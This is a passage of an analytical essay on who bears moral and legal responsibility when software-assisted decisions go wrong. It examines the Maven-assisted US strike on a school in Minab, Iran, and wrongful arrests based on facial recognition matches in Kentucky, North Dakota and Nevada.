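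### Who could have known, and who could have stopped it

The table combines the published accounts with what each role would normally involve.

| Person or group | Knew or could have known | Could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | That the site had changed | Told those who maintained the database |
| Those who maintained the database | How long ago anyone had verified the entry | Updated it or marked it as unverified |
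| Officials who ordered the opening attack | That more targets in less time meant fewer checks | Attacked fewer targets on the first day |
| Centcom staff who used Maven | What the system did and didn't check | Compared the site with a recent image |
| Officials who ignored warnings, if CNN is right | That the intelligence was years old | Held the target back until someone checked |
| Commander who approved the target | When someone had last verified it, by asking | Refused or postponed the strike |
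| Launch crew | Probably little beyond the coordinates | Almost nothing |
| Palantir | How Maven treated old data, and perhaps what users expected of it | Told users plainly, or added the check earlier |

The analyst knew the most about the building but had no say over the strike. The commander could have stopped the strike but may not have known about the change, so neither clearly meets both conditions for blame. The officials who reportedly ignored warnings come closest, because they would have had both a reason to doubt the target and the power to delay the strike. CNN's claim about them is therefore the most important one for the Pentagon's report to confirm or refute.

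In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the targeting process failed to track a crucial fact. Someone in American intelligence had recorded it almost seven years earlier, but it could not affect the outcome because the note and the target list were in separate systems. Another approver reading the same target list entry would not have helped.

More time could have helped, because a school is a fixed target that analysts can check in advance. If it takes an hour to compare a target with recent images and public records, checking 1,000 targets would take 50 analysts two and a half eight-hour days. The real time may be longer, especially for targets that need much more than a look at a photograph. But for fixed buildings that the military had listed years before, checking depended more on staff and priorities than on split-second decisions.

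### The duty to verify

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not one. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch describes the same duties as customary law, which binds both countries anyway.

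The duty falls on planners as well as on whoever gives the final approval. They must do what is "feasible", which states generally understand to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. They do not have to be certain. A soldier under fire may have only a few seconds to look, but planners who choose a building from a list before a war begins usually have longer.

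There is strong evidence that more checking was feasible in Minab. Satellite companies sold images that showed the walls and the playground, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare images over time. It is unclear whether anyone did so here.

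The Pentagon could reply that a surprise attack on the first day would have paralysed Iran's forces before they could fire back, and that longer checks would have sacrificed this advantage. The law allows for such considerations, but the attacker chose both the date and the number of targets. If choosing to attack 1,000 targets at once made verification infeasible, an army could escape the duty to verify targets just by working faster. A better argument would have to be about this particular site, for example why the strike on it could not wait until the second day.

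Bo argues that the duty to take precautions also covers how software is set up. She says that platforms like Maven let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag how recent the data is, and that failing to set up these functions properly would itself violate the duty. This assumes that the system Centcom used had these functions, while Palantir says that identifying deficiencies in the intelligence was not its responsibility. If only the new version has such a check, Centcom's failure was to assume that the check already existed.

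### Does recklessness make it a war crime?

Breaking the duty to verify violates the laws of war, but it is a war crime only if the individual also had a guilty state of mind. Someone who means to hit civilians acts with intent. Someone who knows there is a substantial risk of hitting them, and goes ahead without good reason, is reckless. Someone who doesn't notice a risk they should have noticed is negligent, and negligence is not enough for this kind of crime.

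Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Human Rights Watch treats serious violations as war crimes if people commit them "deliberately or recklessly". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The Rome Statute seems stricter. Its Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge, which includes being aware that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, judges of the International Criminal Court decided that being aware of a mere risk is not enough. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court, so the answer could depend on who tries the case.

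The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran based its finding on recklessness. In its report of 14 September 2026 (A/HRC/63/61), the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd the same day, though Centcom has denied striking the city. The mission considered the school clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. The Straits Times quotes it as writing that the United States had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

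"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The report is also not binding, as the Hindustan Times reports. The White House and the State Department rejected it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). President Trump had already said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but it does not rebut a finding of recklessness.

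Bo reached a similar conclusion in March, relying mainly on the New York Times's reporting. She accepts that failing to take precautions is not by itself a war crime and that intent is hard to prove in such cases, but she argues that gross failures can be evidence of intent. The school was the direct target of a precision strike, and recent images showed painted walls and play areas. She thinks it would be difficult to argue that those who chose the target neither intended to attack a school nor consciously accepted the risk of doing so.

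Her inference seems too quick. The more obvious it is that the building was a school, the more likely it is that anyone who looked would have known. But the reports suggest that nobody involved in the strike looked, and a person who never saw the playground did not consciously accept the risk of hitting it. The best argument against the charge builds on this:

1. A war crime requires at least one person who intended to attack civilians or knowingly took a substantial risk of doing so.
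2. The people who chose and approved the target believed, from the database, that it was a military base.
3. The analyst who knew otherwise had no part in the attack.
4. A court cannot combine one person's knowledge with another person's decision to create a guilty mind that nobody had.
5. Therefore the strike may have been unlawful, but it was not a war crime.

There is some precedent for this. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because it judged his decision by the situation as it honestly appeared to him at the time. In 2016 the head of Centcom said the strike on the hospital in Kunduz was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Defenders of the Minab planners could also object to the word "indiscriminate", since the two missiles hit precisely the building they were aimed at. The mission would presumably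 answer that an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, and there was none at the school.

The second step is the weakest. If officials saw a warning that this entry was years old and skipped the check to save time, they knew of a risk. How substantial it seemed to them would depend on the warning's content. A note that the site has new walls and a separate entrance would indicate a much greater risk than an alert that appears on half of all targets. If someone avoided looking because they suspected what they would find, their ignorance would be a weak defense.

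A harder case is an official who knows that some entries are wrong but not which. Suppose that one target in 100 is really a civilian building, and that such mistakes are independent. For any single target the risk is 1%, which may not seem substantial. But for someone who approves all 1,000, the probability of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

so a wrongful strike is practically certain. Even at one mistake in 1,000 targets, the probability is about 63%. The law usually judges each attack separately, which favours the official. It would also be wrong to call every large campaign reckless, since no target list is perfect. What matters is whether the official had a good reason for accepting the error rate, and how cheaply more checking could have reduced it.

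Investigators need records to settle any of this. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* warns that military AI can make mistakes harder to trace to people, because users may see a system's inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. It also notes that digital logs can preserve evidence. In the Minab case, a log of which alerts appeared, who opened the file and for how long would probably be more useful than an explanation of how Maven ranks its targets.

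### Commanders and the state

Superiors can be guilty of war crimes they neither committed nor ordered. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is criminally responsible for the crimes of subordinates if the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute uses the "should have known" standard, while Additional Protocol I refers to information that should have enabled the superior to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a violation.

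The doctrine only partly solves the problem of scattered knowledge. A commander can be guilty without knowing of a crime, but only if a subordinate committed one. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there is no crime for which to hold the commander responsible, however badly he or she ran the headquarters. If one official recklessly ignored a warning, and recklessness is enough for a crime, a superior who should have known that staff were bypassing such warnings could also be guilty. So could a superior who later learned what the official had done and did nothing. The commander who approved the target is a separate case because he or she took part in the attack directly.

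The state's responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. A government must make reparation for violations by its forces, including compensation and rehabilitation, according to Human Rights Watch, and must investigate possible war crimes. The argument about combining knowledge is also much weaker when applied to a state, because the United States employed both the analyst who knew about the school and the officers who attacked it, and it was the government's job to connect their systems. The mission's statement that "the US" was aware of the risk makes good sense as a finding about a state, but to convict a person, a prosecutor would have to show who was aware.

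### Early use of Maven in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether decision support makes civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026, Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (2026), in which Shabibi compares alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there. Manson's reporting dates the arrival to December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. Airwars has tracked such strikes since 2007, and the study compares the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

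| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths are due to the higher average.

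That higher average is weak evidence that strikes had become more dangerous. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With so few cases, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the risk had stayed the same. The average number of deaths per strike is even less stable, because one strike on a crowded place can change it a lot.

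The number of strikes clearly rose, but other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without new software.

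Maven may still have contributed. It was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. The early versions also performed poorly. According to Manson, they detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, though that result is not specific to Somalia, where the developers had collected much of the training footage. Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers those who claim it did, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either.

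Monthly figures would help a little. If strikes became more frequent as soon as the rules changed, months before Maven arrived, the rules would be the likelier explanation. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not. Outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. As an exception, Centcom's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets of particular strikes in Iraq, and Airwars identified a 20-year-old student among the dead. The Pentagon could make the comparison itself if it recorded when its staff used the software.

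## Police cases: arrests made on facial recognition matches

Outsiders can learn more about a wrongful arrest than about a wrongful strike, because the person arrested can sue and the officers may have to testify. Three people arrested after facial recognition matches have gone to court in Kentucky, North Dakota and Nevada. None of these cases had reached a verdict as of the latest reports, so many of the details are still allegations.

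### How a face search works

An investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a still from a security camera. Software reduces the face to a set of measurements, compares them with those of every face in a database, and returns the most similar faces as a ranked list of candidates. A blurred probe image makes the list less reliable because the software has less to compare.

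A facial recognition search may rank the right person well below the top result. Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026) describes a murder case in which police searched with a photo from an Instagram account. One search returned ten candidates and ranked the defendant, Tybear Miles, eighth. In another, the top five results were all different pictures of him. If the photo did show Miles, an officer who looked only at the top result of the first search would have investigated someone else.

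The software may also give each match a percentage score. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon over an attempt to lure a child from a restaurant 300 miles from his home, after a search returned him as a 93% match, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026). Such scores normally measure how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person, and they don't reflect how many other people look just as similar.

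### Why large databases return innocent people

Suppose police search a database of 10 million people, with one photograph of each. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly counts as a match. If it is one in a million, the average number of innocent people who match is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the culprit is in the database and the software recognises him 90% of the time, he adds an average of 0.9 correct matches per search. Over many such searches, about 8% of the matches (0.9 / 10.9) would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other invented rates, and for searches with only a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database.

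| False match rate | Innocent people matched | Share of matches that are right, culprit in database | Share that are right, even chance he is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 8% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 | 47% | 31% |

The calculation is the same as at the station, but at most one person in 10 million is wanted here, compared with one traveller in ten there.

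If the database has no photograph of the culprit, every match is wrong. Software that always returns ten candidates will then return ten innocent people, and the results may look no different on the screen from a list that includes the culprit.

A large database is also more likely to contain someone who looks very much like the culprit. This makes a photo line-up a poor way to check a match, as the case of Jalil Richardson shows. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that software in Jacksonville, Florida, rated him an 85% match for a man selling a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work. The only other known investigative step was a photo line-up, which police showed to the buyer and his brother. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points out that police choose the other faces in such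 a line-up to resemble the software's candidate, not the culprit. The candidate is there because the software found that he resembles the culprit, so a witness is likely to pick him even if he is innocent.

Even a correct match does not show who committed the crime. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a man it calls Nick, whom Jacksonville deputies accused of soliciting a child online. Someone else had copied photos of Nick from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer, and the software seems to have correctly identified him in them.

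### Osorio v. Kilmer

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his driving licence was fake and refused, and he left. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's cameras through facial recognition software. It linked the man to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer decided the profile was also Osorio's, for reasons nobody has recorded. Images in the court file suggest that Osorio and the man at the bank had little in common except being Black men with facial hair.

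Kilmer swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools, and that it matched the video. He did not mention facial recognition. A court issued a warrant, and police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and took him to Kentucky. He spent 15 days in custody before he got bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after Osorio showed he had been at work in Nebraska when the man visited the bank.

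Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police to have probable cause for an arrest. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) explains this as a practical judgement that, on the facts known to the police, there is a fair probability that the person committed the offence. Courts have avoided setting a percentage for "fair probability". It can be less than 50%, but 8% would probably be too low.

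A warrant normally protects the officer who applied for it, because a judge has independently found probable cause. It does not protect an officer who got it through false or misleading statements if two things are true:

- The officer knew that the statements were false or misleading, or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- Without them, the application would not have shown probable cause.

Leaving out an important fact can also mislead a judge. The Supreme Court added another limit in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), holding that a warrant does not protect the officer who applied for it if every reasonably competent officer would have seen that the application was too weak.

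In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. In his warrant application, Kilmer linked Osorio to the bank only by claiming that the pictures matched. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he got Osorio's name.

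Kilmer had cited *Snyder v. United States*, a precedent under which an officer's failure to check information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith replied that nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and that the unchecked information came from an FBI file, not from AI.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. This defence is partly a legal version of the knowledge condition, since it excuses officers who could not reasonably have known they were breaking the law. Kilmer argued that no earlier case had declared it unconstitutional to rely only on facial recognition. Meredith answered that earlier cases already forbade arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and that the violation was obvious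 even without them. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then requests a warrant, citing his "investigative tools".

Comparing a match to a toy is misleading, because a toy adds no information about anyone. A match in the middle row of the table raises the chance that a particular person is the culprit from one in 10 million to about one in 12, which is a good reason to investigate him but not to jail him. Richard McMonagle, a judge in Cleveland, made a better comparison in a murder case when he treated a match as equivalent to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough by itself for probable cause, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

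In his ruling, Meredith had to assume at this stage that Osorio's version was true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still get immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than run a search. A single trial judge's decision doesn't usually make the law "clearly established" elsewhere, so a detective in another state could try the same defence.

### Lipps v. Fargo

A woman used fake identification to steal money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI's software, which returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Wendela reports in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that the photo used for the search was connected to a fake ID and was not a confirmed image of the thief. If so, even a perfect match might have led to the wrong woman,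 as it did with Nick.

Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, received the match and asked for a nationwide arrest warrant. Federal marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent nearly four months in jail in Tennessee and about two more in North Dakota, until her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the thefts. Prosecutors dismissed the charges, and she went free on Christmas Eve. She says she had lost her home, car and belongings by then.

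In September 2026 she sued Heck and the city for $10 million. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her allegations that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance video, that no bank employee had identified her, that no record connected her to North Dakota, and that Heck did nothing to corroborate the match.

The city and Heck accept that the arrest may have been wrong but deny that they broke the law. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they deny that Heck presented the match as a positive identification or that he stopped investigating once he had it. They say that investigators used facial recognition alongside other methods and that other agencies ran the searches. They admit that Fargo's police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house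 training in its use.

West Fargo's police had the same match and reportedly sought no charges against Lipps. If that is right, the match was not enough to put her in jail; a detective also had to apply for a warrant. The match and the application were both but-for causes, like the flag and the officer's approval at the station, assuming that nothing else would have led Fargo's police to a woman in Tennessee. Fargo is right that the harm began with another agency's search, but Heck's application was no less a cause.

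The contrast also weakens any excuse based on automation bias, because it suggests that a police officer could see this match and hold back. It does not prove that Heck was careless, since West Fargo may have been investigating different thefts or had less evidence of other kinds. West Fargo also knew more about the tool. It held the licence, and Lipps says that its policy prohibited officers from relying exclusively on a match. Heck worked for a force with no such policy and received the result second-hand. If nobody told him how weak a match is, more of the blame for his ignorance falls on the city for failing to teach him. But he could have asked whether a woman from Tennessee had been in Fargo without understanding the software.

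### Killinger v. Reno

In September 2023, security guards stopped Jason Killinger as he left the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino's facial recognition system had matched him to a man banned for falling asleep on the premises. Officer Richard Jager, a rookie, arrived and found that Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photo. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* cites a newspaper report that the software had rated the match 100% certain.

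Jager phoned his sergeant, Carl DeSantis, who told him to arrest Killinger and confirm his identity from his fingerprints. Jager suggested that Killinger might be conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department, which issues the licences. Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs and says he needed treatment for his shoulder afterwards.

The fingerprints could have settled who Killinger was, but police need probable cause before they arrest someone. Jager also had better evidence than Heck or Kilmer did. He had independent documents, and he explained them away because of the match.

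Even very accurate software would flag innocent people at a casino. If it compared 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 1,000 banned people, it would make 10 million comparisons. A false match rate of one in 10 million would still produce about one wrong match a day.

According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager took full responsibility in a deposition in January 2026. He testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a match needs corroboration and there was none. He has since had training and says he would decide differently now. But accepting full responsibility does not make him solely responsible. He also testified that the force customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses, and that he had made such arrests many times, perhaps hundreds. If that is true, the arrest followed routine practice and was not one inexperienced officer's lapse. The casino has settled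 with Killinger, and in March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed him to add the city as a defendant.

### When a city has to pay

Employers often have to pay for their employees' wrongs, but federal civil rights law treats cities differently. The Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train officers can count as such a policy, but only if it shows deliberate indifference to people's rights. To prove this, plaintiffs usually need to show a pattern of similar violations that should have alerted the city. Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, so a city may have to pay even if its officer does not.

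To meet this test, Killinger can argue either that accepting matches from businesses was a custom, which Jager's testimony supports, or that the city should have trained officers who regularly made such arrests. The city's lawyers described the casino's software as "so reliable" that officers asked for the casino's help in identifying suspects. That might help excuse Jager, but it also suggests the practice was well established.

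Lipps has a harder task, because having no written policy is not in itself a policy of relying on matches. She would need to show that Fargo ignored an obvious need for training. West Fargo's police say they received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use the software, which makes that need look more obvious. Biometric Update still gives the city a reasonable chance of winning.

| | Osorio | Lipps | Killinger |
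|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | The detective | A neighbouring force | A casino |
| Rule or custom in the arresting officer's force | A match is only a lead | No written policy | Accept matches from reputable businesses, according to the officer |
| Evidence against the match | Looked different, was at work in Nebraska | Bank records from Tennessee | Identity documents |
| Warrant | Yes | Yes | No |
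| Time in custody | 15 days | Nearly six months | Several hours |

The table compares the police forces that sought the arrests. Florence's policy makes Kilmer's position worse, because he had notice that a match was not enough, but it gives Florence a better defence. In Reno, the local custom gives an officer who follows it more of an excuse but weakens the city's defence.

### From the vendor to the judge

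The vendor is least directly involved in the arrest. Lipps says that vendors tell police in printed disclaimers to corroborate matches, and she has not sued Clearview. As with the station's software company, such a warning protects a vendor only if users can act on it. A vendor gives officers contradictory advice if it prints "investigative lead only" under a score of 100%.

Whoever runs the search controls what the detective learns about it. West Fargo police could have told Fargo police what kind of photograph they had used and whether there were other candidates. In the Dillon case, the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search for a smaller force nearby, using a database that Pinellas County maintains. Dillon has sued all three agencies.

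The detective decides what to check and what to tell the judge. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon, alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the probe image, Dillon's denial, his distinctive features, and a search of licence plate records that had found no sign of his vehicles near the scene. If Dillon proves this, the detective is to blame for more than trusting a machine, because he knew facts that cast doubt on the match.

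As Jager's supervisor, DeSantis could have corrected the detective's mistake by telling him to believe the driving licence. Instead, he told Jager to make the arrest, so he is responsible for that instruction as well as for supervising Jager.

When questioned about a wrongful arrest, police often point to the judge's review of the charges. *The Washington Post*'s *‘That wasn’t me’* describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in a state she had never visited. When the *Post* asked one Maryland force about her arrest, the force answered that an independent judicial officer reviews all charges for probable cause. Records from another force in the case show that it did not disclose the facial recognition match when it sought charges.

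In such a case the detective is a supplier and the judge is the decider. A judge who never learns about the match cannot ask how many other candidates there were, just as the police officer in *Martin v Watson* could not tell that the neighbour's accuser was lying. The judge's signature then does little to reduce the detective's responsibility. If the application is visibly weak, as The Florida Trib found in Nick's case, the judge has failed too, and so have the prosecutors who pursued the case. They owe Nick an explanation, but he could not get damages from them, because American law gives absolute immunity to judges for their rulings and to prosecutors for decisions to charge.

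### How many wrongful arrests?

By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom American police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after bad matches, Reason reports. The true number is probably higher, because the count would leave out anyone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail or never found out about the match. Williams did not learn for years that facial recognition had led police to her, and by then it was too late to sue. Police in the Cleveland murder case also hid their use of the tool from the judge, according to the ACLU of Ohio.

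Killinger's lawsuit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests in Reno alone, but an arrest can be unlawful even when police have the right person. Police who rely only on a facial recognition match are lucky if they arrest the right person.

Police argue that the tool gives detectives leads they would not otherwise have. In the New Jersey murder case, officers had only a nickname and an Instagram account until the search returned Miles as a possible match. His sister and a former girlfriend then recognised him in surveillance footage. Because they knew him, their evidence was much stronger than a stranger's choice from a line-up, but it showed only that he had been nearby, not that he fired the gun.

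The Jacksonville sheriff's office calls facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox", and Sheriff T. K. Waters has said he would throw out any officer who offered a match as probable cause. The 15 cases do not prove him wrong about the tool. Nobody has published how many arrests follow a match, so the cases cannot give an error rate, and witnesses misidentify people too. But his office had a part in the arrests of Richardson, Dillon and Nick, so its officers do not seem to work as he describes.

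### What counts as corroboration

Many police forces already require more than a facial recognition match. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires the officer to establish through other evidence that the matched person is the perpetrator. Under a policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities, a search may generate leads but does not by itself establish probable cause.

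How well such rules work depends on what officers accept as other evidence. A search in the middle row of the table returns, on average, ten innocent matches and 0.9 of a right one. If a detective compares the faces and rejects half of the innocent people but never the culprit, the share of remaining matches that are right rises only to 0.9 / 5.9, or about 15%, because the software had already selected people who look alike. If she instead checks who was in town on the day of the crime, and only one in 1,000 innocent candidates was, the share rises to 0.9 / 0.91, or about 99%.

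A second look at the face is therefore weak corroboration, and the European two-person check has the same weakness if both people only compare pictures. Phone records, work schedules and bank statements are much better because they do not depend on appearance. They would have cleared Osorio, Lipps and Richardson before their arrests. These records are less decisive when all the candidates live near the scene.

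Skitka's experiments with orders to verify suggest that a rule in a manual may not change much, and Florence's rule did not stop Kilmer. Disclosure makes such a rule easier to enforce. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered prosecutors to tell Miles which software they had used, what is publicly known about its error rates, and which photograph they had searched with, though not to hand over its source code. Maryland, Montana and Washington require police to tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition. But disclosure before trial may come too late for someone who has already spent months in jail. A New Jersey bill would act earlier by limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants. A judge could do something similar without a new law by asking everyone who applies for a warrant how the police first got the suspect's name.
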